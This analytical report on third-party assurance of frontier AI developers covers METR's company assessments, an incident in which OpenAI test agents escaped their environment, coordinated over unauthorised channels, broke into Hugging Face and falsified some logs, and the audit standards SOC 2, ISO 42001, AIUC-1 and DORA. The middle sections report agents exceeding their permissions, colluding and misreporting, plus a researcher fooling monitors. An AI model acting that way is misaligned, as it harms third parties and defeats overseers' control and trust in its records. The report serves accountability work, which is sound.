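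1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, its own use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of its progress.
3. METR tested the models and prepared a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
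5. METR wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

METR examined what each company was running internally, whereas a system card describes one model at its launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to catch misalignment. Such assessments can also test safeguards that customers never encounter. In a separate project that fed into the report, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought a real model would find this very hard, because monitors that could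 read its planning would catch it almost immediately.

The public report would be little help to an insurer choosing between two of the four providers, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The findings were also soon out of date, because OpenAI began training the internal model behind the July attack in May or June, well after the assessment window had closed. METR had warned that the risk would probably grow within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

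### What the companies could withhold

In 2026 the four companies had no right to approve what METR published, which was an improvement on its earlier investigation. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. In 2026 METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made only minor edits in response.

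But METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn for any reason before approving its information for publication, and METR would not have told the public. If one of the four had withdrawn because it disliked its private report, the insurer's risk officer could have read about three companies without learning that a fourth had taken part.

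Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because it comes from an outsider who saw the removed material. But METR's conclusions concern rogue deployments, so the statement would still be true if a company had removed evidence that it had missed a deadline in its safety framework.

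METR also says its need for good working relationships affected what it published. It rarely contested redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but the reluctance to contest redactions is more worrying, because buyers can't tell what a less dependent assessor would have insisted on publishing.

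### How OpenAI discovered the attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two models. One was an internal research model that it never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

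| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates after an outage and takes the affected system offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
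| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its models' role |

OpenAI's first public account made the detection sound better than it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. The later technical report shows that the alert concerned the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's own systems, and that nothing at the time linked it to Hugging Face.

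OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors OpenAI had in July would probably have done worse, because the company has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

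### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the findings and the terms. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

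METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits covered only computation, yet their value is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of a complete AAL-1 audit.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

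When an investigator depends on a company for data, the company may leave out something relevant. On its first two visits, METR's team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some duplicates. The team then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents that sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

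That was a sensible check, though a sample of 100 messages can't rule out small gaps. Even if the team had traced all 100, as many as 3% of all messages could have come from agents missing from the data (1 − 0.05^(1/100), at 95% confidence). That would be about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 messages.

The investigation revealed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report still left out the agents' exact prompt.

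The transcript analysis was the weakest part of the inquiry. If all three investigators had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the investigators, called the AI's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

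Agents made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts examined. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the falsifications along with the true entries.

### Were the terms too restrictive?

The formal investigation period was 18 days, although The Indian Express said OpenAI limited it to a single week. The newspaper also said that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed the researchers in for only a few days, so the full story may not have come out. That criticism is fair in substance because the team had so little data from before 7 July.

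The limits on subject matter were more serious. METR did not investigate the agents' unauthorised communication during training, which began in May, or their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. It also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's response. An officer who has to state that the provider's safeguards were in force would have wanted these assessments most.

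METR had recently published a proposal for such investigations. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply. The OpenAI inquiry did not cover three topics from that proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

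OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the internal model. After receiving OpenAI's comments, METR changed the report's emphasis and tone in places. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report noted.

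METR responds to this kind of criticism by noting that access is voluntary, and that companies may refuse to let investigators in if they see another company suffer for doing so. METR says this concern affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its findings. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions during a busy period and providing more data when asked.

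This is a good reason for METR to have accepted the terms. The public knows more than it would have if METR had refused, and the extra visits show that an investigator can win better access by pointing out gaps. But the reply doesn't make the report stronger evidence about the questions METR could not ask. It also implies that METR may write more mildly than it would if it had a legal right to enter.

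The inquiry also provides little evidence of how companies treat incidents that nobody else has noticed, because OpenAI invited METR in after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and OpenAI had admitted its part. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't know, because reporting is voluntary. His doubt was reasonable, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic said after OpenAI's disclosure that it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests.

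### Was the internal model "Critical"?

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity. Four days after the admission, Nolan reported that several safety experts thought the models in the attack had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought it had reached Critical on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

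The threshold can be met in two ways. The case is weaker for the first, which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnson acknowledged that the attack might not show this, because it may not have involved the most severe flaws.

OpenAI's technical report supports its critics on the second point, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. In it, OpenAI says the incident demonstrated that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or planned the attack for them.

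OpenAI could answer that hundreds of agents did this work, while the threshold describes what "the model" can do. METR's findings partly support this, because the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But a criminal with the model could also run hundreds of copies, so if the threshold is meant to anticipate harm, it would make little sense to exclude what copies can do together. The critics have a strong case on the second condition, though the word "novel" leaves room for argument.

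OpenAI has never answered them directly. It gave Nolan no answer about the rating. On 28 July, it promised to review the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee after its investigation. On 18 August, in its statement about slowing development, OpenAI treated the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as separate developments. Its 26 August explanation did not include a rating for the internal model.

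On 1 September OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which could mean only that OpenAI had never rated the internal model. Two days later, in Astra's safety overview, OpenAI called the model "our first model to reach the Critical level". This implies that the internal model had not reached that level, but OpenAI didn't say why. OpenAI may have had good evidence for this, but it has published nothing about the internal model comparable to the results of Astra's expert-led trials.

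OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required, but only after the attack. It stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July and paused some training of other models for two weeks. The rating matters more for the period before 19 July, when the model was running without the monitors that might have caught it. OpenAI can fairly say that it was still measuring the model's ability and could not have known the result in advance, but that uncertainty is a reason to contain an untested model as if it might turn out to be Critical.

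METR might have helped settle the dispute, but the rating was not among its seven questions. If OpenAI's promised revision of the framework defines Critical differently, there may never be a ruling on whether the internal model met the old definition.

### What the insurer's own logs would have shown

On 17 July OpenAI, much like the insurer's risk officer, was a customer that had read about an incident at a supplier and wanted to know whether its data were safe. OpenAI's own systems contained the evidence that its agents were responsible, but the company took three more days to make the connection.

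An insurer that used OpenAI's models in July would have found no evidence of the incident in its own records. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The insurer's logs would have listed the usual models, replies and error codes, and rerunning a benchmark or comparing old and new answers would have shown nothing unusual either. The insurer could learn from the August reports that OpenAI had left its monitors off during a dangerous test and that staff had missed warnings since May.

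The attack is relevant to the officer even though her insurer buys only released models, because it didn't involve only a research prototype. About 5% of the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. That version differed from the insurer's mainly in the safeguards around it, so it matters more whether the production safeguards would have worked. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that they would have prevented the incident. METR thought it likely that the hacking filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had agreed not to investigate this. The officer therefore has to rely on OpenAI's word and METR's educated guess for the question that matters most to her.

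An internal model that never goes on sale can also affect later products, for example by generating their training data. METR did not examine whether this one had done so. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 19 July agents running a different internal model in the same family as Astra regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says that this model's later training differed from Astra's, and that later training shapes much of a model's behaviour. Customers cannot check how much the two models have in common.

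The agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems gained control of a research cluster and reached secret credentials. Customer data were unaffected, but METR did not test the barrier between research and production. The insurer depends on that barrier, because an intruder on the production side might be able to read claims files or switch off filters.

### What kind of check this was

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment:

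- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun its tests, review its methods or examine whether its evidence supports its conclusions.
- Robustness tests a safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses.
- Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

METR's 2025 review of gpt-oss was confirmation, because METR assessed experiments that OpenAI had designed. The Frontier Risk Report was mainly a robustness exercise, because METR chose its own question and ran its own tests, though it relied on the companies for much of the background. During the weeks inside Anthropic, a METR researcher also supplemented the company's work by attacking its monitors on its behalf.

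The July inquiry is harder to classify, because the Forum had in mind assessments of models and safeguards rather than investigations of incidents. It was partly a robustness exercise, since METR did its own analysis of the transcripts and reached a different view of the agents' motives. It was also supplementation, because OpenAI used the findings in its own report. It was not confirmation, because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to verify its claims.

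The officer mostly needs confirmation, which includes checking whether a developer's tests met its own internal requirements. METR did very little of that in either of its 2026 exercises. Even thorough confirmation might not be enough for her, because the Forum's paper excludes assessments of regulatory compliance.

METR did not place either exercise on the AAL scale. The Frontier Risk Report fits best at AAL-1, with some of the access expected at AAL-2. METR had access to raw reasoning and information about internal monitoring, well beyond the queries and few documents of a basic audit. But it had only a month, and because a company could leave without explanation, it could have stopped METR from reporting negligence, which an AAL-2 audit is supposed to detect.

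The July inquiry produced AAL-2 evidence on a very narrow subject, what the agents did that week. The team read raw records, interviewed staff and tested whether its data were complete, so its account deserves moderate confidence. As an audit of OpenAI, the inquiry barely reaches AAL-1, because six days is shorter than the few weeks that even AAL-1 audits typically take. An AAL-2 auditor would also have examined the records of OpenAI's decisions, starting with the advice on 27 June that the test need not stop.

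## SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 reports

Hardly any customer can send investigators into an AI company, as METR did. Customers usually receive standard audit documents, which outside firms prepare once for all customers. The insurer's risk officer might have a SOC 2 report on the provider's internal controls, an ISO 42001 certificate for its AI management, and an AIUC-1 certificate for a particular AI agent. None of these standards requires an auditor to check whether a model crossed a capability threshold.

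### Inside a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants. Its criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the provider chooses which of the others to add. A full report has four main parts:

1. In management's assertion, the company states that its description of the system is accurate and that its controls are sound.
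2. In the opinion, the auditor states whether the evidence supports that assertion.
3. In the system description, the company sets out which products, sites and staff the report covers.
4. In the last part, the auditor lists the controls, the tests and the results.

The assertion is a vendor attestation, but an outsider has tested it. Deen Cadi CPA (2026), an accounting firm that sells these examinations, says the benefit is independently examined evidence rather than management's word alone.

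A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often twelve months, and only Type II reports include the detailed test results. A provider could design a good procedure for approving changes to its filters, ignore it after the date the report covers, and still have a clean Type I report.

The officer should read the test results as well as the opinion, because an auditor can give a clean opinion and still list exceptions, which are cases where a control failed. If staff closed 24 of 25 former employees' accounts on time, the auditor may decide that one late closure didn't undermine the control. Even if an auditor checks 25 accounts out of several hundred and finds no exceptions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11% (1 − 0.05^(1/25), at 95% confidence).

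Providers often exclude their cloud host's controls from the report and refer customers to the host's own report. They also list controls left to the customer, such as protecting access keys and closing accounts when its staff leave. If the insurer neglects those customer controls, the auditor's conclusions may not hold for its account.

If the audit period ended in September and the officer signs her statement in December, the provider will typically cover the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed. No auditor has examined that letter, so she has only the provider's word for those months.

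The AICPA is updating its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the October draft adds points of focus on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the management of training data. Points of focus guide companies and auditors but are not separate requirements. Model monitoring comes closest to the officer's problem, but a provider could monitor a model without comparing the results with a threshold. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although providers could adopt them sooner.

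### What ISO 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which a company runs its AI work. The certifying auditor checks that the company has such a system and follows it, but the company decides how much risk to accept. A provider that set a reckless capability threshold could still earn a certificate if it had assessed the risk, recorded the decision and reviewed it on schedule.

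The certificate is short, and its most useful line is the scope. If the scope is "provision of an API", the auditors may never have looked at how the company trains models or what its researchers run internally. The officer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls, shows which ones the company applies and gives its reasons for leaving any out. Some exclusions are harmless, but a frontier developer would need a strong reason to exclude the control on testing AI systems.

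Customers see less of the auditor's work with ISO 42001 certification than with a SOC 2 report. ISO auditors report failures to the company, which can usually keep its certificate by correcting them. If an auditor found that an AI provider had skipped a threshold test and the provider then fixed its procedure, its customers might never find out.

Leading providers hold both SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced an accredited ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, and OpenAI has offered business customers a SOC 2 Type II report on its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. A report on commercial products may well leave out research systems, such as the cluster that OpenAI's agents took over in July.

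### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 certification also requires outsiders to attack the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. The July 2026 version, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, contains 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. At least every three months, outside experts must test the agent for harmful outputs, answers outside its job, invented facts, unauthorised tool use and any other serious risks identified for that agent.

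These tests suit a claims department well. AIUC describes an agent that might make an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. An auditor would check the agent's permissions, transaction limits and action records, and a tester would try to make it exceed those permissions and limits. An insurer whose agent proposes payments would learn more from this audit and testing than from a SOC 2 auditor's review of old accounts.

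CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that the standard requires fewer controls for an internal agent with little access to data than for a customer-facing one with sensitive data. A company with good AI governance may finish certification in five to ten weeks, and the certificate lasts a year if the quarterly tests continue. Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited audit firms, says that auditors review production code, settings and logs, while AIUC sends the agent thousands of hostile prompts.

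Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, already had an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report when it announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* also lists the coding assistant Cursor as certified, and Sensiba carried out its first full assessment on Cresta, a customer service platform. All three companies sell applications, and a certificate for an application doesn't show how the developer of the underlying model behaved. Certified companies must vet their model suppliers, but the requirement mentions only data handling, personal information, security and compliance.

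Two AIUC-1 requirements come closer to the subject of safety frameworks. A company must "implement or document guardrails" against the use of its system for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The word "or" weakens both requirements because it lets a company document guardrails without implementing them. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them.

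In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It would give a buyer evidence about both the company's controls and the agent's behaviour, which is an improvement on either one alone. But the combination doesn't call for comparing the model with the provider's thresholds, because neither standard does.

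Three months between tests is also a long time when a provider can switch models in an afternoon, as OpenAI did in February. AIUC wants financial institutions to reassess an agent after any material change to its model, safety settings or routing, but the insurer can do this only if it knows about the change.

### An underwriter's incentives

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies had reason to please the companies that paid them to rate their debt. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. The company also discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment.

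The founders' argument has merit, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to reject careless firms or charge them more. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, which creates a "de facto audit" of the technology.

But an underwriter loses no more than the policy limit. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) summarises AIUC's premise as the danger that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Under a policy with that limit, the underwriter would pay at most a quarter of such a loss. It would have good reason to prevent wrong refunds and data leaks, but much less reason to study the rare catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

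The incentive is probably weakest for the largest developers. They would buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that cover on that scale doesn't exist. A small policy still shows that someone outside the company examined a risk and accepted part of it, though the officer would want to know which part.

She should also check her own company's insurance policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes insurers adding "absolute" AI exclusions to some professional and directors' liability policies, while others sell cover specifically for AI. Under such an exclusion, her company might have to bear the cost itself if her statement about the provider turned out to be false.

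### Annual assessments of model providers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, addresses model developers more directly in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls with instructions for auditors. Version 1.1 came out in June 2026. The group's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year. Under the guidelines, auditors should confirm that the assessment covers the provider's training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems, and major changes such as a new model architecture.

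The yearly assessment could cover the research systems that a report on commercial products leaves out. However, the auditor starts by collecting whatever SOC 2 and ISO reports the provider already has. Unless the auditor checks the scope carefully, the assessment could rely heavily on the same documents already in the officer's file.

The guidelines on secure development are more demanding. The auditor obtains a complete list of the models that the provider developed or modified during the period and compares it with training logs and deployment records, so that the provider can't leave one out without being noticed. The auditor then checks that each model in a sample went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. The auditor also verifies that the provider signs its model files and validates them before deployment.

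The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers not to rely solely on a provider's audits. It also advises auditors to ask how a customer keeps its assurance up to date when the provider updates or retrains a model.

The table shows how far each document reaches, assuming that its scope includes the service the insurer buys.

| Claim | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 | AI Controls Matrix assessment |
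|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | No | No | No | No |
| Testing | No | Whether a testing process exists | Tests of the agent, but not against the provider's thresholds | Whether sampled models had certain tests before release |
| Safeguards | Only those among the listed controls | Whether a process exists for managing them | The agent's own guardrails, with quarterly tests | Whether input and output filters exist and someone monitors them |
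| Identity | Partly, if the auditor tested approvals for model changes | No | The agent version tested, if the scope names it | Whether the provider signs and checks model files |
| Disclosure | Exceptions in the tested controls | No | Test results in the audit report | Whether the provider fixed earlier audit findings |

### A clean report and a broken threshold

Suppose a provider's SOC 2 Type II report covers January to December. One control requires staff to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. Three hundred people left during the year. The auditor checked 25 of them and found that all their accounts had been closed on time. The other access controls also passed, so the auditor gave a clean opinion and listed no exceptions.

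In June the same provider tested a new model and found that its hacking ability exceeded the capability threshold. The framework required extra filters before release. The filters weren't ready, but the provider released the model anyway.

The auditor made no mistake, since the opinion concerned the listed controls and those worked for twelve months. The report might even have included a control requiring a named executive to approve each release. The auditor would have passed that control after finding the executive's signature for the June release, whether or not the decision to approve it was correct.

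An auditor could also check whether a provider kept to its thresholds, since accounting firms already add outside criteria to SOC 2 examinations for subjects such as health data. An extra criterion might read: "Before releasing a model or using it widely within the company, the provider compares the model's test results with every capability threshold in the current framework. The provider applies the required safeguards and keeps them running."

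The provider would have to supply dated copies of the framework, raw test results, the record of each release decision and a tamper-evident log of when its filters were on. It would also have to supply a complete list of its models, which the auditor could compare with training logs, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends.

A provider has far fewer model releases in a year than employee departures, so the auditor could check every release instead of a sample. For each release, the auditor would identify which version of the framework applied, compare the decision date with the release date, and have specialists rerun some of the tests. The June release in the example would fail immediately because the filters started running after the model was released.

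Sampling would work poorly for the filters. If the log has one entry for each of the year's 8,760 hours and a filter was off for two weeks, an auditor who picked 25 hours at random would miss the outage about 38% of the time ((1 − 336/8,760)²⁵). Software can read the whole log, so the auditor doesn't need to sample it.

Vague thresholds would be harder to audit. Accountants' professional standards require criteria that are objective and measurable enough for different examiners to reach similar conclusions. xAI's old limit on dishonest answers would easily have met that requirement, and the auditor could have listed the 71.9% result as an exception. With a threshold such as "meaningful uplift", the provider would first have to define the phrase. The officer would then have a more precise threshold, but a provider that expected an audit might choose a very lenient definition. The auditor would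 only be checking compliance, so would have no reason to object.

The extra criterion would also improve disclosure, because a broken threshold would appear in a report that every business customer can request. It wouldn't appear quickly, since a report for the calendar year might arrive in February, eight months after the June release.

### Box-ticking and shared audits

Critics complain that companies collect certificates to satisfy a requirement on a buyer's form. Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses the auditor and the scope for both SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged SOC 2's credibility. The AICPA evidently sees a problem too, since its Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

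An audit with a narrow scope can mislead buyers even when the auditor is careful. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside the scope. Desai's firm sells such audits, including for AIUC-1, so the warning is partly an argument for buying better ones. It is still correct, and the clean report in the example would mislead buyers in this way.

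Defenders reply that one common report spares thousands of customers from conducting separate audits. If 5,000 customers each commissioned a basic AAL-1 audit at $300,000, the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues, they would spend $1.5 billion, and the provider would have to host almost 100 audit teams a week. Sharing one AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost each customer $200.

The argument for sharing audits is strong, but it doesn't justify what the current ones leave out. Sharing makes the omission harder to excuse, because thousands of customers could split the cost of an extra criterion and each would pay little.

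AIUC acknowledges in its own submission that sharing carries a risk of "correlated false confidence", where many institutions depend on a few assurance firms or testing methods and may all be wrong together. For example, if the auditor doesn't notice that a model is missing from the provider's list, all 5,000 customers will have the same gap in their files.

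## What a contract can require: banks under the EU's DORA

In the insurer's contract, the provider promises to follow its published safety policies. The insurer's lawyers must have negotiated that promise, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes it in its standard business terms. A contract could also require the provider to supply the evidence that is missing from audit reports, if the provider agrees. European banks are unusually well placed to ask for this, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to secure audit rights from technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

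### The standard terms

The table compares OpenAI's services agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will materially match its documentation | Authority to sign the contract; the service itself comes "as is" |
| Safety framework | Not among the policies in the contract | Not among the policies in the contract |
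| Audit | A copy of the latest outside audit reports, once a year | No audit clause in the main terms |
| Changes to the service | Email if an update materially reduces functionality | No notice clause in the main terms |
| Limit on damages | The last 12 months' payments, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct | The last 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |

The OpenAI column follows the May 2025 agreement. A version dated 1 January 2026 has replaced it but kept the 12-month limit and the customer's right to leave after a loss of functionality, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a page that tracks the text. Google Cloud also publishes standard terms, but they don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline agreement for the same account. A large buyer may therefore have different rights from a small one.

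Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in these terms to report a crossed threshold or a lapsed safeguard. OpenAI's duty to announce reduced functionality probably wouldn't cover a missing filter, because removing a filter lets the service do more. Customers may also end the contract if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, but they have only five business days from the update to do so, and the clause doesn't oblige OpenAI to tell them about the update.

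OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* promises notice of personal data breaches "without undue delay". It also allows customer audits, at the customer's expense, as far as data protection law requires. Neither right would have helped customers in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without affecting customer data. Anthropic emails customers when it changes its commercial terms or usage policy, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* isn't on the list of documents that trigger an email.

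Previews come with even fewer promises. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude all warranties for beta services and make customers responsible for overseeing the agents they use.

### Suing over a published policy

Both agreements contain a clause stating that the contract and the documents it lists are the whole agreement. A safety framework is a statement to the public, so a customer that wants to sue over it must first show that it became part of the contract, which the clause makes difficult.

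An OpenAI customer has one argument, which rests on OpenAI's warranty that its services will match their "Documentation". OpenAI defines this as whatever documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A system card is public and describes filters that are part of the service, so a missing filter might breach the warranty. The argument is weaker for the *Preparedness Framework*, which mostly describes how OpenAI makes decisions. OpenAI would answer, and an arbitrator might well agree, that documentation means technical manuals, and that OpenAI listed the policies it wanted in the contract and left the framework out.

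An Anthropic customer could instead argue that if Anthropic breaches a framework it has published, it also breaches the contract. Anthropic promises to obey the laws that apply to providing its services, and California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, so this argument wouldn't make the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* binding.

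The law on misleading statements may cover what the contract leaves out. In general, a customer can claim for misrepresentation if the provider made a false statement of fact and the customer relied on it and lost money as a result. "We ran these tests before release" is a statement of fact, so it could support a claim if it were false. A promise about the future, such as "We will halt development if a model reaches Critical", is a misrepresentation only if the company never meant to keep it. An entire-agreement clause, which says that the written contract is the whole agreement, usually doesn't protect the provider against a claim of fraud.

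Regulators can also act. The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business claims, and California forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they followed their frameworks. A regulator's case might punish the provider without compensating the insurer.

The insurer would also have to prove a loss. If a hacking filter failed for two weeks and nobody exploited the gap, the officer's statement was false, but the insurer may have suffered no loss that an arbitrator could measure in money. If it did lose money, the limit on damages would normally apply. An insurer that pays $50,000 a month could recover at most $600,000 after a year, or $150,000 after three months. It would do better to negotiate for prompt notice and the right to end the contract at little cost.

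### What DORA adds

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the EU. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises technology suppliers, explains that DORA affects suppliers through their customers' contracts. A bank's negotiators can truthfully say that they aren't allowed to sign without certain clauses. If the officer's insurer is in the EU, its negotiators can say the same.

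Under Article 28, a financial firm stays fully responsible for its legal duties when it outsources work. It must check a supplier before signing, keep a register of its contracts and plan audits according to risk. If the service is technically complex, the firm must make sure its auditors have the right skills. It must also be able to end the contract if the supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract, or shows weaknesses in managing technology risk.

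Article 30 requires every technology contract to describe the service and oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects it. When the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. The firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator get unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If using those rights would affect other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

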